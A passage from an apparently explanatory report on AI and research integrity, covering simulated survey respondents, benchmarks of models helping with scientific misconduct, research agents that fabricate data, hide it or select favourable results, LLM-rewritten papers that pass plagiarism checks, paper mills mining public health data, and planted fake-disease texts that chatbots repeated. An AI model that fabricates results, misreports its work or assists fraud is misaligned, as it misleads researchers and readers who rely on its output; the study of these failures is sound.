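Some researchers use machine-generated answers on purpose. In "silicon sampling", they give a model the profile of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children, and ask it to answer as that person would. They repeat this with many profiles to simulate a population. This isn't fabrication if they disclose it, but the answers may not reveal anything about real people.

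The case for simulating survey respondents is partly that real surveys are slow and expensive, and fewer people agree to take part than in the past. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which compares language models with a conventional statistical method, also argues that the biases models absorb from human writing can be useful here, since they include real differences between social groups. A hospital team could try its questionnaire on 500 simulated nurses in an afternoon and fix confusing questions before surveying real nurses.

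The objections mostly concern replacing human answers with simulated ones. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. A model trained on accounts of an experiment can reproduce its result without being able to predict the result of a new one. This is a limitation for surveys, which are most useful when the answer is not yet known.

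Models also tend to give survey answers that are too similar to one another and too socially desirable. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers were more alike in meaning than the others. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier evidence that models describe themselves more favourably when a questionnaire looks like a test of their character. A simulated survey about drinking or missed medication might therefore make people look healthier than they are.

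A role can also affect some answers and not others. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found that simulated social groups differed plausibly in their preferences, but these differences collapsed on questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Westwood's system did vary its performance, naming 95.5% of state capitals when playing a person with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who hadn't finished high school. But it had been instructed to imitate human limits, and a system can follow a stereotype about education without accurately reproducing what a particular group knows.

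A simulated electorate might give the right percentages even if many individual answers are wrong, which is enough when only the group result matters. It is reasonable to rely on this for a question like voting intention, where real polls can show whether the simulation works. It is less useful for a new question, because accurate results on old topics don't guarantee accurate results on a new one.

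Researchers can do better by combining simulated and real participants. Suppose a team uses a model to predict how 2,000 nurses would feel about scheduled naps, and it predicts that 70% would welcome them. The team also asks 200 of the nurses, chosen at random. The model predicted that 68% of these 200 would approve, but only 56% do. Subtracting this 12-point error from the 70% prediction gives an estimate of 58% for the full group.

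This corrects the model's average bias, but it improves on an ordinary survey of 200 people only if the model predicts fairly well which nurses will approve. If its individual predictions are no better than guesses, the other 1,800 add nothing, and the team could simply report the 56%.

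## Do AI models refuse to help with misconduct, and do research agents commit it?

The Italian team asked a model for data for its fake eye trial, and the model supplied them. Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, so someone planning fraud may get no help or may have to try several models. A research agent can also produce false results for a user who wanted an honest study.

### How often models refuse

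*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) contains 270 scenarios covering ten areas of research conduct, including fabrication, plagiarism, authorship, peer review and data privacy. The imagined users range from people who don't realise that an action is wrong to people planning to deceive.

Each scenario has five versions, for a total of 1,350 requests. Four are requests for improper help, and they range from "most overt" to "most covert" in how plainly they reveal the problem. The fifth is an honest request about the same situation. In one scenario, a researcher's computing budget runs out after 95 of 100 planned rounds of training. In the improper versions, the researcher asks for help filling or hiding the gap, and in the honest one, for help reporting the 95 rounds and explaining why the run stopped.

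The team sent the requests to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026. On average, the models refused 79% of the most overt requests, 56% of the overt ones, 45% of the covert ones and 28% of the most covert ones. Newer models usually refused more often than older ones from the same company. GPT-5.5 classified which responses were refusals, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

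Better disguise explains only part of the drop in refusals from 79% to 28%. Many of the most overt requests ask whether an action is acceptable, and answering "no" counts as a refusal. The merely overt requests make the violation just as clear but ask the model to do the work. Nearly half of the drop occurs between these two versions, so models seem to be better at advising against misconduct than at refusing to carry it out.

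### Recognising misconduct and helping anyway

A model might help with misconduct because it fails to recognize it. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested this explanation on eight models. In one conversation, they asked a model whether fulfilling a request would involve misconduct. In a separate conversation, they sent only the request.

The models labelled 92% of the improper requests as misconduct, including 91% of the most covert ones. But they refused only 33% of the most covert requests, compared with 85% of the most overt. They complied with about two-thirds of the most covert requests they had labelled as misconduct. Among all improper requests that a model had labelled as misconduct, compliance ranged from 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

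The 92% slightly overstates how well the models recognised misconduct, since they also labelled about a quarter of the honest requests as misconduct. If a model that couldn't tell the difference would label 25% of requests as misconduct, the models really recognised (91 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 88%, of the most covert requests. The gap between recognition and refusal is still large.

The use of separate conversations is a bigger limitation. Asking whether something is misconduct directs the model to that question, but it may never assess this when a user asks for a table or a paragraph. People can also overlook a problem they would notice immediately if told to look for it.

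If so, asking the model to assess the request first should help. Meguimtsop and Acuna tried two additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a service's operator gives the model before the user's first message. In one, they told the model to state whether a request would facilitate misconduct or a questionable practice before responding. In the other, they listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone violate them.

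| Share of requests refused | No added instructions | Assess the request first | Reminder of principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All improper requests | 58% | 87% | 86% |
| Most covert requests | 33% | 76% | 71% |
| Honest requests | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The increase in wrongly refused honest requests looks small, but most real requests are probably honest, so even a small increase could affect many of them. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were improper, assessing each request first would block 29 more of them and wrongly refuse 396 more honest ones. The reminder would block 28 more and wrongly refuse 198 more, so it seems the better choice for a university that runs its own assistant. Both methods would probably refuse fewer honest requests in practice, because the honest requests in the test describe suspicious situations and most real ones don't.

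The remedies also worked much better on some models than on others. The instruction to assess first raised DeepSeek V3.2's refusal rate for the most covert requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31%. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the instructions out.

### Longer conversations

SciIntBench uses single messages, but a real user can keep asking. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, tested how readily 13 models would help people submit unsuitable or fraudulent papers to arXiv. Their requests fell into five classes, ranging from an amateur's question about where to post a theory of gravity to a request for help submitting bad papers under a rival's name.

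GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a March 2026 reprint of a *Nature* article. But when the conversation continued, every model eventually helped with at least some of the requests. This doesn't show that every model helped with fraud, because one of the requests, an amateur's question, was not dishonest.

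Claude models resisted best in the 13-model test, and Grok models and early versions of GPT did worst. Anthropic's Claude Code designed and ran most of that test, which could have favored Claude, but Meguimtsop and Acuna, who used an OpenAI model as their main judge, also found the lowest compliance in a Claude model. In a separate test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 generated content usable for fraud about 1% of the time, compared with over 30% for Grok-3. The 13-model test defined help more broadly, also counting information that would let users carry out the fraud themselves.

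These figures don't measure how often researchers get help with misconduct, because nobody knows how often they ask for it or how they phrase it. The figures also describe models that companies have since replaced. Newer models have usually refused more often than older ones, so the newest may do better. However, Queen and Zou found that weaknesses in ability tend to disappear faster than patterns of preference and judgment. A model that labels a request as misconduct and then fulfils it doesn't seem to lack ability, so this problem may last longer than invented references.

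### Tasks that nobody could finish honestly

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, studied what agents do when the user hasn't asked for anything dishonest. They wrote 33 research tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, such as analysing a file with column headings but no data. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. They gave each task to seven models that could execute code, read files and write reports. They then labelled the results by hand, using checklists written in advance.

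Yang and colleagues classed 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) as explicit misconduct. Their headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs in which the work was flawed but involved no misconduct. Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed one of the 33 tasks, GPT 5.2 failed two and Kimi 2.5 Pro failed twelve. No model failed the tasks that created an incentive to tune its method on test data or report only flattering metrics, both well-known bad practices in machine learning. The models did worst when data were missing or the task required a particular tool or procedure.

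In Claude's one failure, the agent was given an empty file of sensor readings but reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and issued a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file. In another task, Kimi turned an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making nano-copper, filling the gaps with a centrifuge speed and a solvent that it attributed to the literature. Mistakes like this could injure someone who follows such a procedure.

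The agents had instructions not to stop, ask questions or report failure, which ruled out the only honest response. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions by running the three missing-data tasks three times on each model, with and without them. The instructions had little effect on how often agents made up data, but made them less likely to disclose it. With the instructions, agents completed the report using synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and failed to disclose it in 13 (20.6%). Without them, agents used synthetic data in 35 runs and failed to disclose it in 2 (3.2%).

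This comparison is less precise than it looks, because the 63 runs were 21 combinations of model and task, each repeated three times, and the agents mostly behaved the same way each time. The evidence is closer to four or five hidden fabrications in 21 cases against one or none. The models made up missing data in 57% of the runs under pressure, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that they always did.

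An engineer who needs to know which machine is about to break can't use a report built on synthetic numbers, even if they are labeled as synthetic. Yang and colleagues also often found a warning in one section of a report, while the invented numbers were presented as real in tables and recommendations elsewhere.

### Four faults in automated research systems

Other faults occur even when the task is possible. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can run experiments and write papers about them. They invented a puzzle that involved sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't rely on answers from their training text.

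The first test was whether the systems chose convenient benchmarks, meaning test datasets that make a method look good. The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2's results were more worrying. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left those scores out.

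Data leakage occurs when information from the test data, which researchers hold back to measure final accuracy, gets into training. Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest leakage. They found no sign of leakage in either system. But in seven of 40 runs, the system used only part of the data or generated its own, and the papers did not always disclose this. Three of those runs reported perfect accuracy.

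To test for misused metrics, the researchers offered the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors to make one look worse. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the prompt mentioned first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted measures that had not been requested.

Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Both systems try several experiments and use a model to pick the most promising one. Luo and colleagues gave this model five finished experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the experiment with the best results on the training and validation data (which researchers use to develop and choose methods) had the worst test score. A sound procedure ignores test scores, so reversing them should not have changed the model's choices.

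| Experiment chosen, judged by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Choosing a method by its test score makes results look better than they are. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system tests them on 100 examples. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the five will score about 75% on average, by luck. A paper that reports only that score describes a real measurement but exaggerates how well the method works.

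These faults are hard to see in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had another model check a set of projects for them, half of which contained the fault in question. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, though it still flagged 30% of the sound projects.

### Wrong numbers in agents' papers

Both of those systems are old, but newer agents also write unreliable papers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems and together produced 135 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21 of these passed an AI judge's integrity check.

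Few of the 114 papers showed obvious cheating. Two contained hard-coded results, meaning numbers written directly into the program rather than computed. Another 15 misreported the results of the methods they were meant to improve on, and three open-weight models produced 12 of these.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a number misleads readers as much as an invented one, but it looks more like poor record-keeping than deceit. They also tried a second AI judge on 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as the first, so the pass rate of 21 in 135 depends heavily on the judge.

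Other results vary widely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none passed verification. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the logs and code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate of misconduct, but they show that agents can report disappointing results.

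### Searching for the desired result

Many researchers now let agents choose and run their statistical analyses. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 20% had adopted coding agents.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would pick out the results that support a hypothesis when told to. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analysed the same survey data 20 times to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Few of the human teams that had already studied this question with the same data had concluded that it does.

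Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex did so in 3. When the agents were given only the role of a researcher who believed the hypothesis, the counts were 5 for Claude Code and 4 for Codex. When the agents were instructed to select results that fitted the hypothesis, the counts were 18 for Claude Code and 5 for Codex.

When the instructions asked for supporting results rather than being neutral, Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%. The agent's use of rules for reaching a verdict, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant, changed more. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, but only two of 20 did when it was asked for supporting results.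 The conclusion alone would mislead a reader, but anyone who studied all the estimates would see that most were too uncertain to support it.

Agents have also selected results without being asked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a study in which agents repeated nearly the same training run many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the effect of this selection.

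Researchers can reset an agent and rerun it from scratch, which they can't do with a human analyst, who remembers what the first analysis found. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning the agent this way on resampled versions of the data. If the agent's choice of analysis depends on the results, the method corrects the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

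### Why training could produce this

Yang and colleagues suggest that language models fabricate because they generate plausible text where information is missing and because later training rewards them for finishing tasks. That reward could matter a lot if graders see the report but not the data behind it, because a convincing fabrication would then score as well as genuine work.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a complete report, 0 for an honest statement that the data are missing, and −1 for a report it recognises as fabricated. If it catches a fraction p of fabrications, fabricating earns

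(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

points on average. This is more than 0 whenever the grader catches less than half of the fabrications, so training would make them more common. If stopping honestly earned half a point instead, fabrication would pay only when the grader caught less than a quarter. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by checking the data more often or by giving more credit for stopping.

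The explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues tested finished models without varying their training. Agents kept making up data after the instructions against stopping were removed. They could have learned in training to finish no matter what, or they could have been imitating research reports, which nearly always contain results. Training two copies of one model, and rewarding only one of them for stopping honestly, would help separate the two causes.

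### Is it misconduct?

The American rule depends on what a person intended or knew, and there is no agreed way to establish either for a language model. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that honesty depends on what the speaker believes, so checking whether an agent's answers are correct can't show whether the agent is honest.

In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a company set its advertising budget according to the previous month's sales, so a simple comparison couldn't show whether advertising increased sales. Gemini generated a code comment suggesting a way to deal with this, but then used a simpler method and reported a return of about 1,099% on advertising. If a human analyst had left that comment, a committee would probably take it as a sign that the analyst knew of the problem. The comment is weaker evidence of what a model knew, because the reasoning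 a model writes down doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer.

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that agents also defend explanations that their own data contradict. A person who did this might be lying or stubborn, but it isn't clear that either word applies to an agent.

It seems reasonable to call an agent's invented readings fabricated, because the word describes where the numbers came from. "Misconduct" also implies a judgment about state of mind, and the evidence doesn't yet support that judgment about an agent. Many of the faults have a more ordinary explanation. For example, the selective reporting that Luo and colleagues found arose because developers had let the component that chose experiments see the test scores.

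Experiments could reveal more than logs. If an agent admitted making up data when the grader could open the original file, but hid it when the grader couldn't, carelessness would be a poor explanation. Yang and colleagues' comparison provides weaker evidence because their instructions forbade the agents to report failure, so some of the concealment may have been obedience.

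## How are language models used to mass-produce papers?

A paper mill is a business that sells authorship of ready-made and often fabricated papers. It only needs a manuscript that a journal will accept, whether or not the results are correct. Paper mills were thriving well before ChatGPT, so language models can't explain all of the recent flood of poor papers. But the models have made it much cheaper to produce fluent text that doesn't match anything already published.

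### The business before chatbots

Paper mills sell to people who need publications for a job or a promotion. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) describes scientists who earn money by ghostwriting for these customers. A manuscript or a place on its author list can cost thousands of dollars, according to *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026).

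Demand for paper mills can be high where careers depend on publishing. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write theirs, or writing for others. That figure includes people who ghostwrote for a colleague, so the share who bought from a mill is probably much lower.

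Some fraudsters copied existing papers and disguised the text with paraphrasing software, which often replaced technical terms word by word. For example, "workflow engine" became "work process motor". Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues named these substitutions "tortured phrases" in *Tortured phrases* (2021). They searched the literature for 30 of them in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT came out. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that weak English doesn't produce such phrases. They are therefore fairer grounds for suspicion than clumsy grammar.

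Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of organised fraud in journals' records. PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, and the team flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total. They flagged most of them because the papers they accepted were retracted or publicly criticised far more often than expected by chance. These 45 editors handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted. The journal retracted about 6% of the papers they handled, compared with 0.2% of the rest. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted.

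The team also followed a company called ARDA, which listed journals where it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the Scopus database dropped some of them, ARDA replaced them with others. One of the journals covered HIV/AIDS care but had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected paper mill products and found that the yearly number was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all papers. Their projections start in 2020, so the growth they measured came before ChatGPT. The figures include only detected papers, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection could make fraud seem to grow faster than it does.

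### Cheap text that passes the checks

A language model can reword a sentence while keeping technical terms such as "workflow engine" intact. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested whether papers rewritten by language models would pass a plagiarism check. Three of them used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite published health papers, then changed the numbers to suggest a slightly different group of patients. Each fake took about two hours to produce.

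They ran the fakes through iThenticate, a leading text-matching program. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source accounted for more than 5% of any paper. According to guidance from the publisher Springer Nature, matches of 1% to 5% with a single source are generally not a sign of plagiarism. The fakes also contained no tortured phrases.

The test covered only three papers, and the researchers corrected some of the models' mistakes by hand. But a mill with similar software could check each manuscript before submission and rewrite any passage that matched too closely.

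### Hundreds of papers from one survey

Paper mills can use publicly available health data to produce new results without inventing any numbers. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from about 10,000 people every two years. Its latest release has over 700 variables, and free software can load them directly into an analysis program.

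Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single predictor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. They found 341 in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The main author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014–2020 and 292 of the 316 from 2021–2024.

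The papers follow a template. Most calculate an odds ratio, which compares how common a condition is among people with different levels of a predictor, and typically adjust for things like age, sex and smoking. Changing the predictor or the condition gives another paper. One group submitted two papers on body shape to different journals at the same time, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and both were accepted.

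ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to have started this rise. Authors must have written nearly all of that year's 33 papers without it, and 33 was already eight times the earlier average. Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI use or attribute any of them to a paper mill. AI assistance is a plausible reason for the later growth, but so are the free software packages and the pressure to publish.

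Maupin and colleagues found more direct evidence of mass production. They counted 411 NHANES papers that studied the same predictor and condition in essentially the same population as another paper. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of NHANES papers overall only doubled. In one year, six papers reported the link between chronic kidney disease and the "oxidative balance score", a measure based on diet and lifestyle. Some of the teams may not have known about one another, since several submitted at nearly the same time.

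### Testing many pairs and reporting one

Suppose a paper mill tests 100 pairs of variables that have no real connection and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, so the mill can expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 of them. If it writes a paper on each of the five and never mentions the other 95 tests, every calculation in the papers can be correct even though all five conclusions are false.

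The NHANES papers in Suchak and colleagues' review covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions, which makes 23,322 possible pairs. If no pair were really related, about 1,166 would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The same thing can happen without a mill if many teams each test one pair and only those with a significant result publish. Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a different significant association or a new version of an earlier one. Suchak and colleagues treated these as 28 tests in one study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

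adjusted p = p × 28 × 3.93 / rank

Here 28 is the number of tests, and 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, which allows for related tests. The 15th smallest p-value, 0.008, becomes 0.059 and is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

That number depends on the correction method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the 3.93, and all 28 associations would have passed it. But those 28 are only the published tests. If researchers had tried all 169 predictors on depression, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction would leave the same 13. Nobody knows how many tests they ran, and even those 13 associations could be misleading, because correcting for chance can't show that one thing causes another.

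Choosing which years of data to analyse gives a mill even more chances. At least 10 of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation used only some of the years available. Two of them studied the marker's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had the relevant data from 1999 to 2020. The papers gave no reasons for this, though there may be innocent ones, such as another variable that the survey measured only in certain years.

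### Other datasets, and agents that do the work

Papers using FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reported drug side effects, have also boomed, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar boom for CDC WONDER, a US government system often used to study deaths. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 datasets and found signs of paper mill exploitation in nine, including FAERS, CDC WONDER and NHANES.

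| Data source | Earlier papers | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS, drug safety studies | About 100 in 2021 | 600 in 2024 |
| CDC WONDER | 88 in 2021 | 1,223 in 2025 |
| All nine datasets | 7,655 in 2022 | 23,005 in 2025 |

Spick and colleagues used earlier publication trends to forecast the number of papers in 2025. The actual number was 11,577 higher, so about half of that year's papers were above the forecast. Some of these could be honest work by researchers who had just discovered the data or who used AI tools to work faster.

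The CDC WONDER papers look especially formulaic. A random sample of 40 had completely different author lists but used the same statistical method and software, split the data the same way and had nearly identical limitations sections. The average number of authors rose from two to eight. Maupin and colleagues suspect that much of the demand comes from junior doctors seeking medical residencies, but caution that some of the papers may be genuine international collaborations.

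Barnett and Spick report that an agent can produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, with no human forming the hypothesis or interpreting the results. The same tools have honest uses. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Hypothesis Generation in Childhood Asthma* openly describes an agent that searches NHANES for variables associated with asthma and then looks for related papers. The search is legitimate if researchers present its results as hypotheses to test on other data.

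A single agent that takes 30 minutes per paper and runs day and night could produce about 17,500 papers a year, more than the total excess of papers that Spick and colleagues estimated for nine datasets. Writing therefore no longer limits a paper mill's output. Mills still have to find journals that will accept the papers, which makes brokers and cooperative editors more valuable.

### Limits on open-data papers

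Some journals have started to refuse these papers. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 FAERS studies in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers that year. In July 2025 it stopped considering FAERS studies that its editors had not invited. Frontiers, which publishes many of the affected journals, has required independent validation of all studies based on health datasets since May 2025. One of its journals rejected 739 FAERS submissions from July 2024 on and published only nine after updating its guidelines in 2025.

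One objection to these limits is that they also block honest researchers. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who studies the FAERS boom, told Retraction Watch that perhaps 60 to 70% of label changes for drugs already on sale come from databases like FAERS. For example, an early analysis of the diabetes drug pioglitazone pointed to a possible risk of bladder cancer that later studies supported. Open data are also especially useful to researchers who can't afford to collect their own. A commenter signing as Liu Wei of Zhengzhou University, whose FAERS papers the article had mentioned, asked for stricter review instead of a ban. Another commenter replied that there were far too many submissions for competent reviewers to do this.

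The Frontiers rule seems better than a ban because an honest team can meet it if a suitable second dataset exists. It also filters out most chance findings. A false result has about a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction in a second, independent dataset, so the five false findings from 100 tests would fall to about 0.1 on average. A mill could still test all 23,322 pairs in both datasets and expect about 29 false findings to pass. Validation does little to remove a bias that both datasets share.

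Barnett and Spick call the bans "a second-best solution" and would rather have researchers register a protocol before they get the data. Suchak and colleagues recommend giving each project an account number, as the UK Biobank does. These measures would make it harder to change a hypothesis unnoticed, but they wouldn't stop a determined mill. The UK Biobank already makes researchers apply for access, yet it is one of the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues flagged. Mills can also switch to another source, which Maupin and colleagues think may partly explain the jump in CDC WONDER papers in 2025.

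### How false work spreads

Once journals publish weak papers, Google Scholar lists them alongside careful ones, whether people or language models wrote them. Three NHANES papers linked low vitamin D to depression, but a more thorough analysis found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed 30 citations for the three papers and two for the more thorough analysis. Someone who judged the evidence by counting papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion.

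Errors can also pass from papers into language models. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of papers from the 1950s. The scanning software had read across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

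Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would use it in a new paper.

A Google Scholar search found the phrase in only 22 papers. One of them, from 2022, matched an advertisement selling authorship on the messaging app Telegram, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Springer Nature retracted that paper. Elsevier first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

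The researcher Osmanovic Thunström tested this kind of spread by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. Two blog posts appeared in March 2024, followed by two fake preprints in April and May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). One of the preprints thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", so careful readers should have noticed the joke. Chatbots soon described the condition as real. Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease AI believed every word*.

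Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that chatbots sometimes named the made-up disease when asked about eyelid discoloration and blue light. In those cases the name probably came from the planted texts, through either training or a web search. Asking about the disease by name is a weaker test, because a chatbot may invent a description of any disease the user mentions.

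A paper in the journal *Cureus* cited the fake preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026 after *Nature* asked about it. A viral post later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but aicentral points out that this number was OpenAI's estimate of daily health questions to ChatGPT.

### Which retractions are linked to AI?

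A journal may retract dozens of paper mill articles at once, but the date of the retractions does not show whether a language model was involved. *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, retracted 119 papers in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). The retractions are good evidence of suspected paper mill activity, but the investigation dates back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Editors had noticed a surge in submissions and in requests to change the authors after submission, which would make sense if someone was selling places on papers already under review. By 2025, the publisher had put notices on more than 1,000 of the journal's articles.

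The same caution applies to Wiley's retractions from its Hindawi journals, which Retraction Watch attributes to suspected paper mills and manipulated peer review. An even earlier wave of retractions, of conference papers that the engineering society IEEE published around 2010, came long before language models could write a paper.

The evidence of AI involvement is much stronger for some individual papers, such as those that contain a chatbot's leftover phrases. A person still needs to check these papers, since Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* found that some papers contained such phrases because they were about AI. Invented references are another clue, but they can come from a careless author as easily as from a paper mill.

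Retractions are also a poor measure of how many papers are mass-produced from open data, because the numbers in those papers are usually real. "It's very difficult to retract these articles for fraud, because there is no fraud," Khouri said. By September 2025, Retraction Watch knew of only two retracted papers based on FAERS, one of which was withdrawn because it listed a co-author who had not agreed to it.

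## Does peer review still catch unreliable work?

Peer reviewers can judge whether a study's question is new and whether its conclusions follow from its results, but they usually have to trust the data. Few reviewers look up every reference, which is probably one reason most invented references in preprints remain in the published versions.

Reviewers also disagree about the parts of a paper they can judge. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, two independent committees assessed the same papers and reached different decisions on about 25% of them (cited in Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*).

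### More papers than reviewers can handle

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May, an increase of 62%. The number of reviewers rose by only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. If each paper needs three reviews, the average reviewer's load went from 3.7 papers to 4.8. Some of the increase in submissions may be seasonal, because of the conference calendar.

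When ACL Rolling Review received too many submissions, its organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), they acknowledged that this could make the reviews worse, and they blamed the overload on the number of honest, properly formatted papers rather than on fraud.

Other computer science conferences have grown just as fast. Submissions to ICLR rose from 11,603 for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026. Submissions to AAAI, a large AI conference, doubled in a year to more than 30,000 and needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them. Language models aren't the only cause, because ICLR's submissions had already grown by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 as the field expanded. But the organizers of ICML, another major machine learning conference, think generative AI has led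 more authors to submit many small variations on one idea.

### How many reviews do models write?

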